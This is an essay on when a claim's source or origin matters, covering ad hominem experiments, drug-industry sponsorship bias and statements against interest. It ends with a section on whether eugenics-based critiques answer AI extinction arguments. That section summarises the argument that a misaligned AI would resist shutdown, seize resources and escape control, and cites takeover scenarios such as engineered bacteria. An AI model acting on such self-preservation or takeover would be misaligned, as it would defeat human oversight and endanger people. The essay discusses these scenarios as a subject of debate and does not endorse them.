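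They rightly count this as another difficulty for people who want to identify fallacies, but it also weakens their own case that the errors are rare. If people who reason badly seldom state their conclusions, a search for fully stated bad arguments will miss most of their errors. Critics face the opposite danger, because they may fill in a sillier conclusion than the speaker had in mind.

They advise asking the speaker why the personal fact matters. The speaker may have a good answer, and the discussion can continue. Or the speaker may deny having meant anything by it, or say openly that nobody should listen to such a person. Asking works better than accusing because the critic doesn't have to know in advance how the speaker will respond.

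Asking is also a good response when someone attacks instead of answering. Hitchcock says a diversion isn't a mistake in reasoning, but he allows a possible exception for discussions whose rules require a reply to the other side's argument. A parliamentary debate might be one. When Trudeau joked about Hees's breath, he was avoiding a correction from a member who knew the aircraft. Whether or not we call that a fallacy, listeners still needed to know whether the jet could reach Biafra.

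Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, explains how an attack can succeed without convincing anyone. If someone insults you each time you speak, you may decide that the argument isn't worth having, and other people may then take your silence for agreement. When there is an audience, the attack marks you as someone nobody should side with. It also shows the speaker's allies how they will be treated if they start to agree with you. So even if Hitchcock is right that crude attacks fool nobody, they could still distort a debate by changing who is willing to take part.

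Aikin thinks some attacks on a speaker are relevant, though. He compares them to appeals to authority, which depend on the speaker's being competent, sincere and fair. If these qualities are reasons to accept someone's word, evidence that the speaker lacks them is a reason not to. Like Walton, he thinks these qualities matter less when the speaker gives an argument. But if the argument is defeasible, the listener still has to trust that the speaker hasn't left something out. For example, young people carrying book bags on a campus are probably students there, unless they are also wearing visitor badges, which a dishonest speaker might not mention.

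### Judging a side by its insults

People often take the other side's personal attacks as a sign that it has run out of arguments. Aikin reconstructs their reasoning as the thought that opponents with better arguments would use them, so insults must be the best they have. Some people go further and conclude that their own case must be good, since their opponents have found nothing wrong with it.

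Inferring from insults that an argument has no answer is itself a kind of genetic reasoning, and it has some value. If an opponent has had every opportunity to answer an argument and only insults the person who gave it, that is some evidence that the opponent has no answer. But it is weak evidence about whether other people have one, because the people who post the most insults are probably not the ones with the best arguments.

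Aikin worries that we are bad at counting fallacies. People who make an ad hominem argument usually think it is relevant, and notice the fallacy only when somebody else commits it. He mentions the commentator Ann Coulter, who complained that liberals rely on ad hominem attacks and in a later book called them "pompous idiots". He compares partisans to sports fans, who tend to see more fouls by the other team.

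Exposure to insults may also affect people's judgment. Aikin describes an experiment in which people read a balanced article about nanotechnology, and some of them also read hostile comments on it. The comments made opinions more extreme among those who already had a view. So someone who has seen enough abuse to complain about it may have become more confident for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Aikin advises people to avoid ad hominem arguments, even relevant ones, when they have other evidence.

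His point about counting also gives us reason to distrust both sides of the fallacy fork dispute. Novella argues with believers in the paranormal and finds many fallacies, while Boudry reads charitably and finds almost none. Experiments are a better way to find out how people respond to learning something bad about a source.

### Attacks on scientists

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, tested this with 439 American college students and then with 199 adults from 39 states. Participants read short scientific claims, each attributed to a named researcher. The claims were about invented or little-known phenomena so that nobody would already have a firm opinion. In one, a Dr. Martinez said that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers.

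Each participant saw six of the claims on their own and six with an extra sentence criticizing the research, the researcher or both. They rated every claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose), and were told to judge whether the claim was true, not whether they liked the scientist. The table shows the average drop in support compared with the same claims on their own. The descriptions are those for Dr. Martinez, but the figures cover all 12 topics.

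| What participants learned | Fall among students | Fall among adults |
|---|---|---|
| His study had no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| He fabricated data in this research | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| He fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| He has been a paid consultant for the powder's maker for over eight years | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| His degree is from a university with very low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
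| Many researchers in his field think he is sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The first four kinds of criticism had statistically indistinguishable effects, and the last two had no clear effect. Criticism over a consulting contract damaged a claim about as much as criticism over fabricated data. The researchers had expected criticism of the data to do the most damage.

These results show that people discount a claim when they learn about a conflict of interest. But this isn't necessarily a fallacy, because the participants saw no data and had only the scientist's word to go on. Barnes and colleagues say they studied what influences people rather than what ought to influence them.

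It is harder to tell whether people discounted by the right amount. If Dr. Martinez made up his data, his study gives no support to the claim about foot powder. If he is only a paid consultant, it should normally give some support. Yet participants reacted about equally to both, so they probably gave too much weight to the contract or too little to the fraud. They also ignored his reputation for sloppiness, which is odd because careless work is unreliable whatever the motives behind it. Perhaps they thought it was only gossip. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people care more about a scientist's honesty and intentions than about ability.

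The experiment can't show whether participants treated a bad source as evidence that a claim was false, because the researchers didn't ask anyone about the claims without mentioning a scientist. One of the claims had an average rating of 3.03 on its own. A 0.8-point drop in support would move it to about 3.8, slightly on the "oppose" side of the scale. If people would have rated the claim 3.8 with no scientist mentioned, they just returned to the view they would have held anyway, which is how an undercutting defeater should work. If they would have rated it 3.5, they overreacted by counting the bad source as evidence against the claim.

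In a blog post about their study, Barnes and his co-authors say they would like others to show the same effect with different materials and methods.

### How reasonable the attacks seem

A group in Amsterdam asked people directly whether personal attacks are reasonable. The group works within pragma-dialectics, a theory that treats argument as a procedure for resolving disagreements, and treats fallacies as violations of the procedure's rules. One rule is that neither side may prevent the other from stating a view or questioning one.

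In *The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies*, Van Eemeren, Meuffels and Verburg (1998) gave 92 Dutch secondary-school pupils 48 short dialogues in which one speaker makes a claim and another attacks the person who made it. By the researchers' standards, 36 of the replies were fallacious and 12 were sound. The pupils, who had never heard of ad hominem arguments, rated each reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable), assuming both speakers were telling the truth.

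*The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2002) reports that pupils gave the fallacious replies an average score of 3.75 for reasonableness and the sound ones 5.29. They rated direct insults the least reasonable, followed by charges of self-interest and then charges of hypocrisy. Five further studies, some about threats and appeals to pity, again found that people judge insults more harshly than charges of hypocrisy.

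Insults are the rudest of the three kinds of attack, so the pupils might have been objecting only to rudeness, but there is decent evidence that they weren't. The researchers say they made the sound replies rude too. They also found that people judged fallacious attacks more harshly in scientific discussions than in political ones, though both settings are formal.

But the researchers' idea of a fallacy differs from that of a bad inference from an origin. In one of their fallacious dialogues, someone says that smoking may not cause cancer because "there are studies which deny it". The other speaker asks why anyone should accept this from a person whose research the tobacco industry sponsors. That seems a fair question, because the first speaker hasn't described the studies and is asking to be believed. In one of the sound dialogues, a scientist boasts of his integrity, and the reply is that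 he has twice been caught tampering with results. Here the scientist's conduct is the subject under discussion. The pupils may have been responding to this difference in relevance, which would be sensible. Their ratings don't show what they would have concluded about smoking.

A later experiment from the group raises the same difficulty. In *Toward an experimental account of argumentation*, Lillo-Unglaube, Canales-Johnson and colleagues (2014) describe a dialogue in which a museum curator says the museum can reopen because the building is in excellent shape and perfectly safe. A journalist replies that a curator may know about art but doesn't know about the safety of buildings. The researchers class the reply as a fallacy in disguise, because the curator never claimed to be an authority. Participants rated replies like this as neither reasonable nor unreasonable. They may have noticed that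 the curator gave no evidence of safety except his word, which the classification doesn't take into account.

Psychologists who use probability theory to study arguments apply a different standard, discussed by Hahn, Harris and Corner in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, in which a source's reliability helps determine how strong an argument is. In *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, Bhatia and Oaksford (2015) reworked one of the Amsterdam experiments to measure how much people changed their beliefs. They found that people are extremely sensitive to whether an attack is relevant as evidence, and that the rules of pragma-dialectics can't explain the results. They doubt that people could suppress this sensitivity even in a courtroom.

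In *Because Hitler Did It!* (2012), Adam Harris, Anne Hsu and Jens Madsen tested the approach on a well-known form of genetic reasoning, the argument that a policy is bad because Hitler favoured it. How convincing this argument should be depends on how much more likely Hitler was to favour bad policies than good ones. In two of their three experiments, the researchers asked participants to estimate such probabilities and used the answers to calculate how convincing the participants should find the argument. In the third, they gave participants the frequencies. In all three, participants' judgments were close to the calculated values.

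So people can weigh a source quite well, given what they believe about it. But outside a laboratory nobody gives them the correct frequencies, and a judgment that is consistent with their own estimates can still be wrong. Someone who thinks that Hitler was wrong about everything, for example, will find the tobacco industry's argument against smoking bans convincing. The calculation will give the same result, because it uses the same mistaken estimate.

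## What a source's interests show once its argument has been given

In the experiments about Hitler, participants knew little about a policy except who favoured it. Usually people hear a speaker's reasons as well, and then it is less clear what the speaker's character or interests can add.

A source's interests sometimes add nothing to its argument, as when a listener can follow every step of a proof about triangles. With testimony, by contrast, the hearer accepts a claim on someone's word without checking the grounds for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that the hearer depends on the reliability and sincerity of other people, often strangers. Reductionist philosophers think testimony's authority has to come from other sources, such as perception and memory, while anti-reductionists think testimony is a source of justification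 in its own right. On either view, evidence that a particular speaker is unreliable is a reason to stop taking that speaker's word.

### What the hearer still takes on trust

Most public arguments mix reasoning with testimony. For example, Wilma, the coal company director who thinks reports have exaggerated acid rain, might cite a survey of 50 lakes that found only three too acidic for fish, and an economic model in which cleaner power stations would cost far more than those three fisheries are worth. She might then conclude that power stations should stay as they are.

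Someone who hears this on the radio is taking a premise on trust, since they haven't seen the survey. They are also trusting that Wilma hasn't left anything out, such as a second survey that found 20 acidic lakes, or damage to forests. Unless they know some economics, they can't tell whether the model makes sense.

Wilma's seat on the board is relevant to whether the survey figure is accurate, whether the model is sound, and whether she left out evidence. It stops mattering to the survey figure once the listener looks up the survey, and it matters much less to the model once an independent economist has checked it. Missing evidence is harder to deal with, because the listener can't discover it just by examining what Wilma said.

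Sometimes our trust in a conclusion depends almost entirely on its source, even though a complete chain of reasoning exists. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Nobody can work through all the positions it examines before recommending a move, so we trust the move because we understand how the program searches.

### Twenty trials of a drug that does nothing

A selection of true statements can mislead. In the comments on Stefan Schubert's essay *Do we underuse the genetic heuristic* (2014), a reader describes Alice, who tells you someone's IQ score only when she dislikes them and the score will lower your opinion of them. Every score may be accurate, but you will end up treating people worse if Alice dislikes them.

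A company can do the same with drug trials. Suppose it runs 20 trials of a drug that has no effect, and each trial has a 5% chance of a favourable result through luck. The chance of at least one favourable result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the company publishes only a favourable one, experts may find no flaw in the trial, because there may be none. The researchers may have assigned patients to the drug at random, kept everyone from knowing who was taking it, and reported the data honestly.

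How much the published trial should change a reader's mind depends on how many trials the company ran and which it chose to publish. Suppose that 30% of drugs like this one work, and that a trial has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the drug works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. If the company ran only one trial, a favourable result raises the chance that the drug works from 30% to 87%. But suppose the company always runs 20 trials and publishes one success if it gets any. Then it was almost certain to have a success to publish if the drug works, and had a 64% chance of one if the drug doesn't. In that case, the published success raises the chance that the drug works only to 40%.

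The reader sees the same article in both cases, but it came to be published in different ways. The company's interests are only a clue to which way it was, and seeing the other trials is much better. A working drug should succeed in about 16 trials out of 20, so a reader who learned that this drug had succeeded in only 1 could be almost certain that it was useless.

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, used a computer model to study how selective use of evidence can mislead a whole society. They based it on the strategy of American tobacco companies from the 1950s onwards, which promoted independent studies that suited them and paid for others, publishing only the helpful ones. In the model, scientists try to find out whether a new treatment is better than an old one that works half the time. The new one is in fact slightly better. Policy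 makers start out doubtful about it and revise their beliefs by Bayes' theorem as they hear results, some from scientists and some from a propagandist. The propagandist passes on genuine results, but only those that make the new treatment look worse. Under many settings, the scientists become nearly certain of the truth while the policy makers become nearly certain of the opposite.

The propagandist does best with many small studies. Suppose it can make 1,000 observations. One study of that size would probably show that the new treatment is better, leaving the propagandist nothing to publicize. If it instead runs 1,000 studies of one patient each, it will have several hundred failures to report and can keep quiet about the successes. More independent scientists don't always protect the policy makers. If each policy maker can listen to only a few of them, the others mainly give the propagandist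 more results that are misleading by chance to choose from. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that outright fraud is unnecessary, and that it is riskier and often less effective than selective reporting.

The policy makers in the model take every result at face value. If they knew how the propagandist chose which results to pass on, they could correct for the selection, so they most need information about the source.

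Selection doesn't require bad intentions. In another version of the model, a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result on each side slows policy makers' acceptance of the better treatment. A comment on Yudkowsky's essay imagines an honest scientist at a drug company whose team works hard to establish that a new drug doesn't cause the side effect most likely to stop its approval. The team is right about that side effect, but nobody thought much about others. The commenter concludes that we should heavily discount any argument from people who will make money if it persuades us, whatever the quality of their evidence. This goes too far, since some evidence leaves little room for selection. If the company had announced all its trials in advance and published every result, its interests would matter much less.

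Antidepressant trials are a real example of selection. Drug companies have to register the trials they use to seek approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, so researchers can compare the registered trials with the published ones. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* describes such a comparison for 74 trials of 12 drugs. The agency had judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those appeared in journals. About a third of the 74 were never published, and nearly all of these were trials the agency had not judged positive. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that antidepressants almost always beat a placebo.

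The missing trials made the drugs look better than they were, but they don't show that the drugs are useless. If each of the 74 trials had a 5% chance of a positive result by luck alone, about four would have been positive, but 38 were. This count doesn't settle how well the drugs work.

### What studies of sponsorship have found

The largest body of evidence on whether funding predicts findings comes from medicine. Lundh and colleagues compiled much of it in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, an international organization that evaluates medical evidence. They collected 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

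Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies reported that the product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would be expected to do so. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had too little data to say whether sponsored studies also under-report harms.

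Lundh and colleagues also looked at whether the sponsored studies used worse methods, and by the usual checks they didn't. Sponsored studies and the others did about equally well at assigning patients to treatments and keeping track of them. Sponsored studies more often did a satisfactory job of keeping people from knowing who was getting which treatment. But the sponsored studies' conclusions agreed less often with their own results. Lundh and colleagues infer that there is an industry bias the standard checks don't detect.

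Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may pay for trials of drugs that they have good reason to think will work. To get around this problem, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, drew on research that compares trials within the same meta-analysis, which address much the same question. Across 2,725 trials, they found no statistically significant link between commercial funding and the size of the reported benefit. But in research that looked specifically at the risk that the funder had influenced the trial, high-risk trials exaggerated the benefit by 12% on average. A preliminary result from a larger project, which Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues report in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, suggests that commercially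 funded trials exaggerate benefits by about 10%.

The economist Tamar Oostrom made an even closer comparison in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), which looked at psychiatric trials that tested the same pairs of drugs but had different sponsors. For example, the manufacturer of Effexor paid for 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials that had other funding. Across all the pairs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

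Oostrom found that the dose, the length of the trial, and the patients' age and severity of illness explained almost none of this difference. Unpublished trials explained much more. Adding the ones she could find reduced the effect of sponsorship by 20%, and she estimates that a complete set might reduce it by as much as 90%, though that estimate depends on guesses about trials nobody has seen. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. She confirmed that companies pay for trials of better drugs and tend to compare them with weaker ones.

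These findings may not apply to every field. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* reports no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder in 178 hand surgery trials. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* reports no association between industry involvement and the size of the benefit in heart disease trials, but only 12% of those trials had no industry funding, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

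### A reason to look harder

If all you know about a drug is that its manufacturer ran a successful trial, you should be somewhat less confident in it than if a university had run the same trial. You should also look for trials the manufacturer didn't publish. But you can't conclude that the drug doesn't work. Sponsored studies are only moderately more likely to be favourable, and plenty of the drugs companies test do work.

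The statistician Jonathan Sterne takes much the same view. In *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (2013), he opposed a proposal to mark down every industry-funded trial on the checklist that Cochrane's reviewers use. He says there is little evidence that such trials are more likely to have flawed methods or involve fraud, and that the main problems are unpublished results and badly chosen comparison drugs. In the case of the flu drug Tamiflu, he sees little sense in calling the published trials biased, because the bias is in any summary that leaves out the negative trials. In his view, commercial funding is no reason to dismiss the evidence, but may be a reason to "search particularly hard" for unreported results.

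Supporters of the proposal argued that the checklist can't catch every way a sponsor might influence a trial. Lundh and colleagues' review supports them on this point. But a reader can allow for undetected bias without pretending to have found a flaw in a particular trial. Cochrane has since developed a separate tool, the Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT), for judging whether the interests of a trial's funders and researchers are a "notable concern".

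### Statements against interest

Interests can also make someone more believable when they make a statement against interest, which is one they would have preferred not to make. An example would be Wilma admitting that acid rain is a serious problem.

Because coal directors are biased against saying that acid rain is serious, Wilma's saying so is much better evidence than her denying it. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that acid rain is serious. If it is, 20% of coal directors will say so in public and the rest will deny it. If it isn't, only 2% will say that it is. If Wilma says that acid rain is serious, the chance that it is rises to 91%, because directors are ten times as likely to say this when it is true. If she denies it, the chance falls only to 45%, because most directors would deny it even if it were true.

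Such admissions seem uncommon in medicine. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-funded trials, 89% of which favoured the sponsor's treatment.

Sterne describes a case in which a source's report didn't entirely serve its interests. The drug company Merck paid for VIGOR, a trial published in 2000 that compared Merck's painkiller Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen. All 13 principal authors either worked for Merck or had financial ties to it. They reported that Vioxx was easier on the stomach, as Merck had hoped, but also that the risk of a heart attack was five times as high with Vioxx as with naproxen. They seem unlikely to have invented the second finding, since it went against their interests.

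The VIGOR report gave a higher heart attack rate for Vioxx than for naproxen, but suggested that this was because naproxen protects the heart and Vioxx merely doesn't. In 2001, a Merck press release said that Vioxx had a good record on heart safety. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after another trial showed that it increased the risk of heart disease. By then an estimated 80 million people had taken it. The heart attack rate in the VIGOR report deserved extra trust because it went against Merck's interest, but the explanation did not, because it was in Merck's interest.

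Someone's interests are also easy to misjudge. Wilma's company may be about to start selling low-sulphur coal, which causes less acid rain. People who leave an industry and denounce it may want to sell a book or please new friends. A speaker may concede something minor to seem honest about everything else. A statement against interest is mainly evidence of sincerity, and Wilma's sincere opinion about lakes is weak evidence if she knows nothing about them.

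Selective quotation is a problem here too. If 2% of 500 coal directors would call acid rain serious even if it weren't, a campaigner could find ten to quote, and each would seem like a rare director willing to speak against the industry's interests.

Disagreeing with one's own group is a similar sign of credibility. *Undiscriminating Skepticism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that an educated person risks nothing by attacking astrology or creationism, because nobody in their circle believes in either. The essay recommends looking at what self-described sceptics do when the evidence goes against something their own side believes. This is a better test than counting the superstitions they reject, but people who just enjoy being contrary can also pass it.

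### Do people pay too little attention to origins?

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Hal Finney suggested the name "genetic heuristic" for correct appeals to a claim's origin. Schubert adopted the term and argued that we probably underuse the heuristic, though he says he isn't completely sure.

His main reason is that people differ enormously in reliability, even within a single academic field, and that we tend to underestimate the differences. Universities give professors roughly the same pay and speaking time in seminars, which makes them look more equal than they are. Incompetent people also tend to overrate themselves. Psychologists have learned a lot about how people go wrong, and if we look only at the direct evidence for a claim, we ignore the information we could get from knowing who believes it.

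Schubert thinks we neglect origins partly because it is rude to question someone's reasoning to their face, and unpleasant to think of people as stupid or self-serving. But we can question their reasoning privately. He also suggests looking for patterns. If Eric ranks his acquaintances in almost the same order for friendliness, beauty and intelligence, the best explanation is probably the halo effect, the tendency to let one good impression of a person influence our other judgments of them.

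In a follow-up, *Reverse engineering of belief structures*, Schubert applies this idea to politics. Suppose ten factual claims bear on whether to have a minimum wage, five in favour and five against. You think the claims are independent and that each has a 50% chance of being true. If everyone on one side accepts all five claims that help them and rejects all five that don't, they are very probably biased, since the chance that they are right about all ten is 1 in 1,024. The same goes for the other side.

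This is a clever way to detect bias without knowing who is right, but it relies heavily on the assumption of independence. Someone who thinks that employers hardly react to higher wages will reasonably give matching answers to several questions. People in debates also tend to mention only the points that help them, whatever they privately think about the rest. If both sides are biased, we have reason to trust both less, but we still don't know whether to have a minimum wage.

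One commenter objected that we shouldn't care how people formed their beliefs when we are deciding whether a claim is true. If someone says the Earth is roughly round, you can check without knowing how they came to think so. This is right about claims you can check, but Schubert is mainly interested in those that are difficult or slow to check, where it may be much easier to assess the person than the claim.

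Schubert's own example shows how this can go wrong. He imagines an academic field, "modernpostism", whose jargon outsiders can't follow. We know its leading figures are dishonest and irrational about other things, so we infer that their professional work is probably unjustified too. But people are often foolish outside their own field and careful within it. We can also be tempted to decide that people are irrational because they disagree with us, and then use that as a reason not to listen. Schubert recognizes a version of this danger. He grants that anyone hopeless at picking out good reasoners should stick to direct arguments, and that Marxists and Freudians produced intricate explanations of other people's beliefs that were generally invalid.

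The experiment with Dr. Martinez and his foot powder suggests that Schubert is half right, because participants may have paid too little attention to competence and too much to motives.

### Five questions about an appeal to origins

When someone cites the origin of a claim or argument for or against it, these questions help to show how much the origin matters.

1. What conclusion is the person drawing? It takes much less to show that we should check a drug trial carefully than to show that the drug doesn't work.
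2. Is the alleged origin established? Proving that Wilma has an interest doesn't prove that it shaped what she said.
3. Does that kind of origin go with error on this kind of question? Sponsorship predicts better results in trials of psychiatric drugs, but perhaps not in hand surgery. If nobody has studied the question, the critic should at least be able to explain how the origin would lead people astray.
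4. What support is independent of the origin? The family feud didn't affect the laboratory test of Ann's well. But if the person under suspicion also chose which evidence to show us, that evidence isn't fully independent, even if every item is accurate.
5. Would the critic apply the same standard to the other side? For example, someone who distrusts warnings about AI because of who pays for them should also ask who pays for the reassurances.

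## Dismissing AI extinction arguments because of the movements behind them

Many people who warn that AI could wipe out humanity belong to a few small, overlapping movements. Some critics trace these movements back to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human race by controlling who has children. Others compare them to religions that expect the end of the world. It helps to look at the argument for the warnings before judging whether these criticisms are a good reply to it.

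### The extinction argument

The best-known version is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares directs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*, the two men concluded that nobody really knows how to make an advanced AI act in line with human interests. Like most AI extinction arguments, theirs goes roughly like this:

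1. Goals are hard to specify. Developers don't know how to give an AI exactly the goals they want it to have.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach if you keep running and have plenty of money, energy and computers. So an AI with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist shutdown and to take resources that people need.
3. AI may become able to overpower people before anyone learns how to control it.
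4. So advanced AI could escape human control and cause human extinction.

Writers on AI call the second premise instrumental convergence. It means that an AI could be dangerous without hating anyone. People can turn off an ordinary program that malfunctions and fix it. But the writer Ozy Brennan explains in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that an AI with the wrong goals wouldn't want us to turn it off, and might drive us extinct so that we couldn't.

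The premises make extinction possible, but they don't show how likely it is. According to Lawfare's review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would manage to overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A critic can press any of these questions or dispute a premise directly, but the premises are not about the people who thought of them.

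### What Gebru and Torres argue

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies that they think belong together. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they ask why so many organizations want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a single system that can do almost any task. According to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they read what leading figures in the movement had written, used investigative reporting on projects and money, and drew on histories of eugenics and related ideas.

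On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they answer that the values behind much of this effort are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition". They describe two waves of eugenics. In the first, which began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, eugenicists tried to control who had children. The second emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation. This table is based on Globaia's digest of the paper's evidence.

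| Ideology | Main idea | Some of the evidence Gebru and Torres cite |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become more than human | Julian Huxley, who popularized the word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962 |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and life should expand without limit | In 1996, leading figures ranked races by "intelligence" on the movement's mailing list |
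| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon surpass humans | A 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people have more children, among the risks to humanity's future |
| Cosmism | Our successors should spread through the universe and remake it | Ben Goertzel, co-author of the first book on AGI, wanted to create "transhuman AGI" |
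| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Leading figures approvingly cite Charles Murray, whom Gebru and Torres call a race scientist |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a way of scoring people that depended partly on IQ |
| Longtermism | The far future matters enormously | Bostrom wrote that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind" |

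Gebru and Torres also point out that the seven groups share members and rich donors, and that they often predict both paradise and doom. They conclude that the race to build AGI harms marginalized groups and concentrates power, and that talk of "safety" helps companies avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems with well-defined purposes instead.

The paper is mainly about why people pursue AGI and whom this hurts. But a reader could easily take it as a reason to think that AI won't cause extinction, that nobody is justified in believing it might, that the people who worry about it have distorted priorities, or that nobody should build AGI. The history supports these four conclusions to very different degrees.

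### Does the history show that the extinction claim is false?

Even if everything in the table is correct, it gives us no reason to think that goals are easy to specify or that advanced AI will be easy to control. Huxley's views on breeding don't affect how computers behave. To conclude from this history that AI won't cause extinction, a critic would have to show that people with this background usually get such questions wrong by being too alarmed.

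*Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, explicitly accuses Gebru and Torres of the genetic fallacy. It compares the acronym TESCREAL to an imaginary ideology called "Demotism", which includes democracy, fascism and communism because all of them claim to involve rule by the people. Someone could then argue that Demotism has killed millions, so we shouldn't risk democracy. You can discredit any view this way if you get to choose what it's grouped with. The post also objects to treating guilt as inherited, since a man whose great-great-grandfather was a eugenicist isn't necessarily one himself.

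These are good objections to the inference that the extinction claim is false. The inference also fails the demand for equal standards. Gebru and Torres place Yudkowsky in the same bundle as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who thinks that AI will be the most beneficial invention in history. If the bundle's ancestry were evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction, it would also be evidence against Andreessen's.

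Torres doesn't judge the claim by its origins either. In the 2023 Truthdig article *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, they attack the ideologies at length but then ask separately whether AGI could kill everyone. They say you should of course care if it could, but they object that nobody has given a plausible account of how it would happen. Bostrom once imagined tiny factories all over the world suddenly producing nerve gas or mosquito-like robots. Yudkowsky suggested artificial bacteria that spread through the air, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. Torres finds these stories unconvincing. They also reject the reply that a superintelligent machine could do things that look like magic to us, because once we allow magic, anything might happen, including our survival.

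This objection is about the argument itself, and it has some force. A person who plays Deep Blue at chess can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them, so extinction arguments don't need to specify an exact method. But we expect that person to lose because people have played strong chess programs many times, and we have no comparable record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence.

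Two years later, Torres reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Truthdig in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. The review is at least as hostile to the ideologies, but this time Torres agrees that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, though Torres doesn't think anyone is close to building one. Torres's opinion of the danger had changed, but their opinion of the movement's origins had not. That makes sense only if the two questions are separate, and it is probably the best available answer to the charge that Torres commits the genetic fallacy.

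### Does it show that belief in the danger is unjustified?

A bad origin can leave a belief without support even if the belief happens to be true. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a paper on disagreements among AI researchers, reports the criticism that the influence of these ideologies undermines the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend. Moral and intellectual legitimacy are different. A shameful history might affect who should speak for humanity, but it affects whether a belief is justified only if it influenced what people believe in a way unrelated to the truth.

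Worry about AI extinction does have historical ties to transhumanism. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, two of the most influential writers on the danger, were both active Extropians in the 1990s. But Brennan complains that Torres often treats everyone who holds one of the seven views as if they held the rest. An effective altruist may find the arguments about AI convincing and reject transhumanism, in which case transhumanism is a poor explanation of why that person is worried.

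Torres has replied in an FAQ that they never claimed everyone who identifies with a letter of the acronym is a TESCREAList. Effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals, for example, don't count. This answers the complaint about people who aren't interested in AI, but not the one about people who worry about AI and accept little else in the bundle.

Still, the idea of a bundle helps in judging how much weight to give its members' agreement. Brennan concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that neither usually has to defend. Both think that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon get very strange, and that AI is one of the most important technologies. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree about nearly everything, including that leaders should be chosen by voting. When an optimist and a pessimist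 agree that AI will transform the world, they may not have reached that view independently, as an outsider might assume. Both may have picked it up from the same books as teenagers.

Agreement among researchers can be much weaker evidence when their opinions share an origin. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that an argument is right, and that a competent researcher is twice as likely to accept it if it is right as if it is wrong. If three researchers examine it independently and all accept it, the chance that it is right rises to 89%. But if the second and third accepted it only because they trusted the first, their opinions add no evidence and the chance is 67%, still more than the 50% you started with.

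The critique could also target a particular premise. *Against TESCREALISM* quotes an article by Dave Troy that traces fears about AI to a "hierarchical and zero-sum view of intelligence". If people in these movements care too much about IQ, as Gebru and Torres say, they might be too quick to assume that a more intelligent being would dominate everyone else. This seems to me the most promising way to use the link to eugenics against the extinction argument, because it at least explains how the origin could have caused a mistake.

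But the premise about capability requires only that an AI be better than people at things like hacking, planning and persuasion. Researchers can test those abilities one at a time, without a scale of intelligence.

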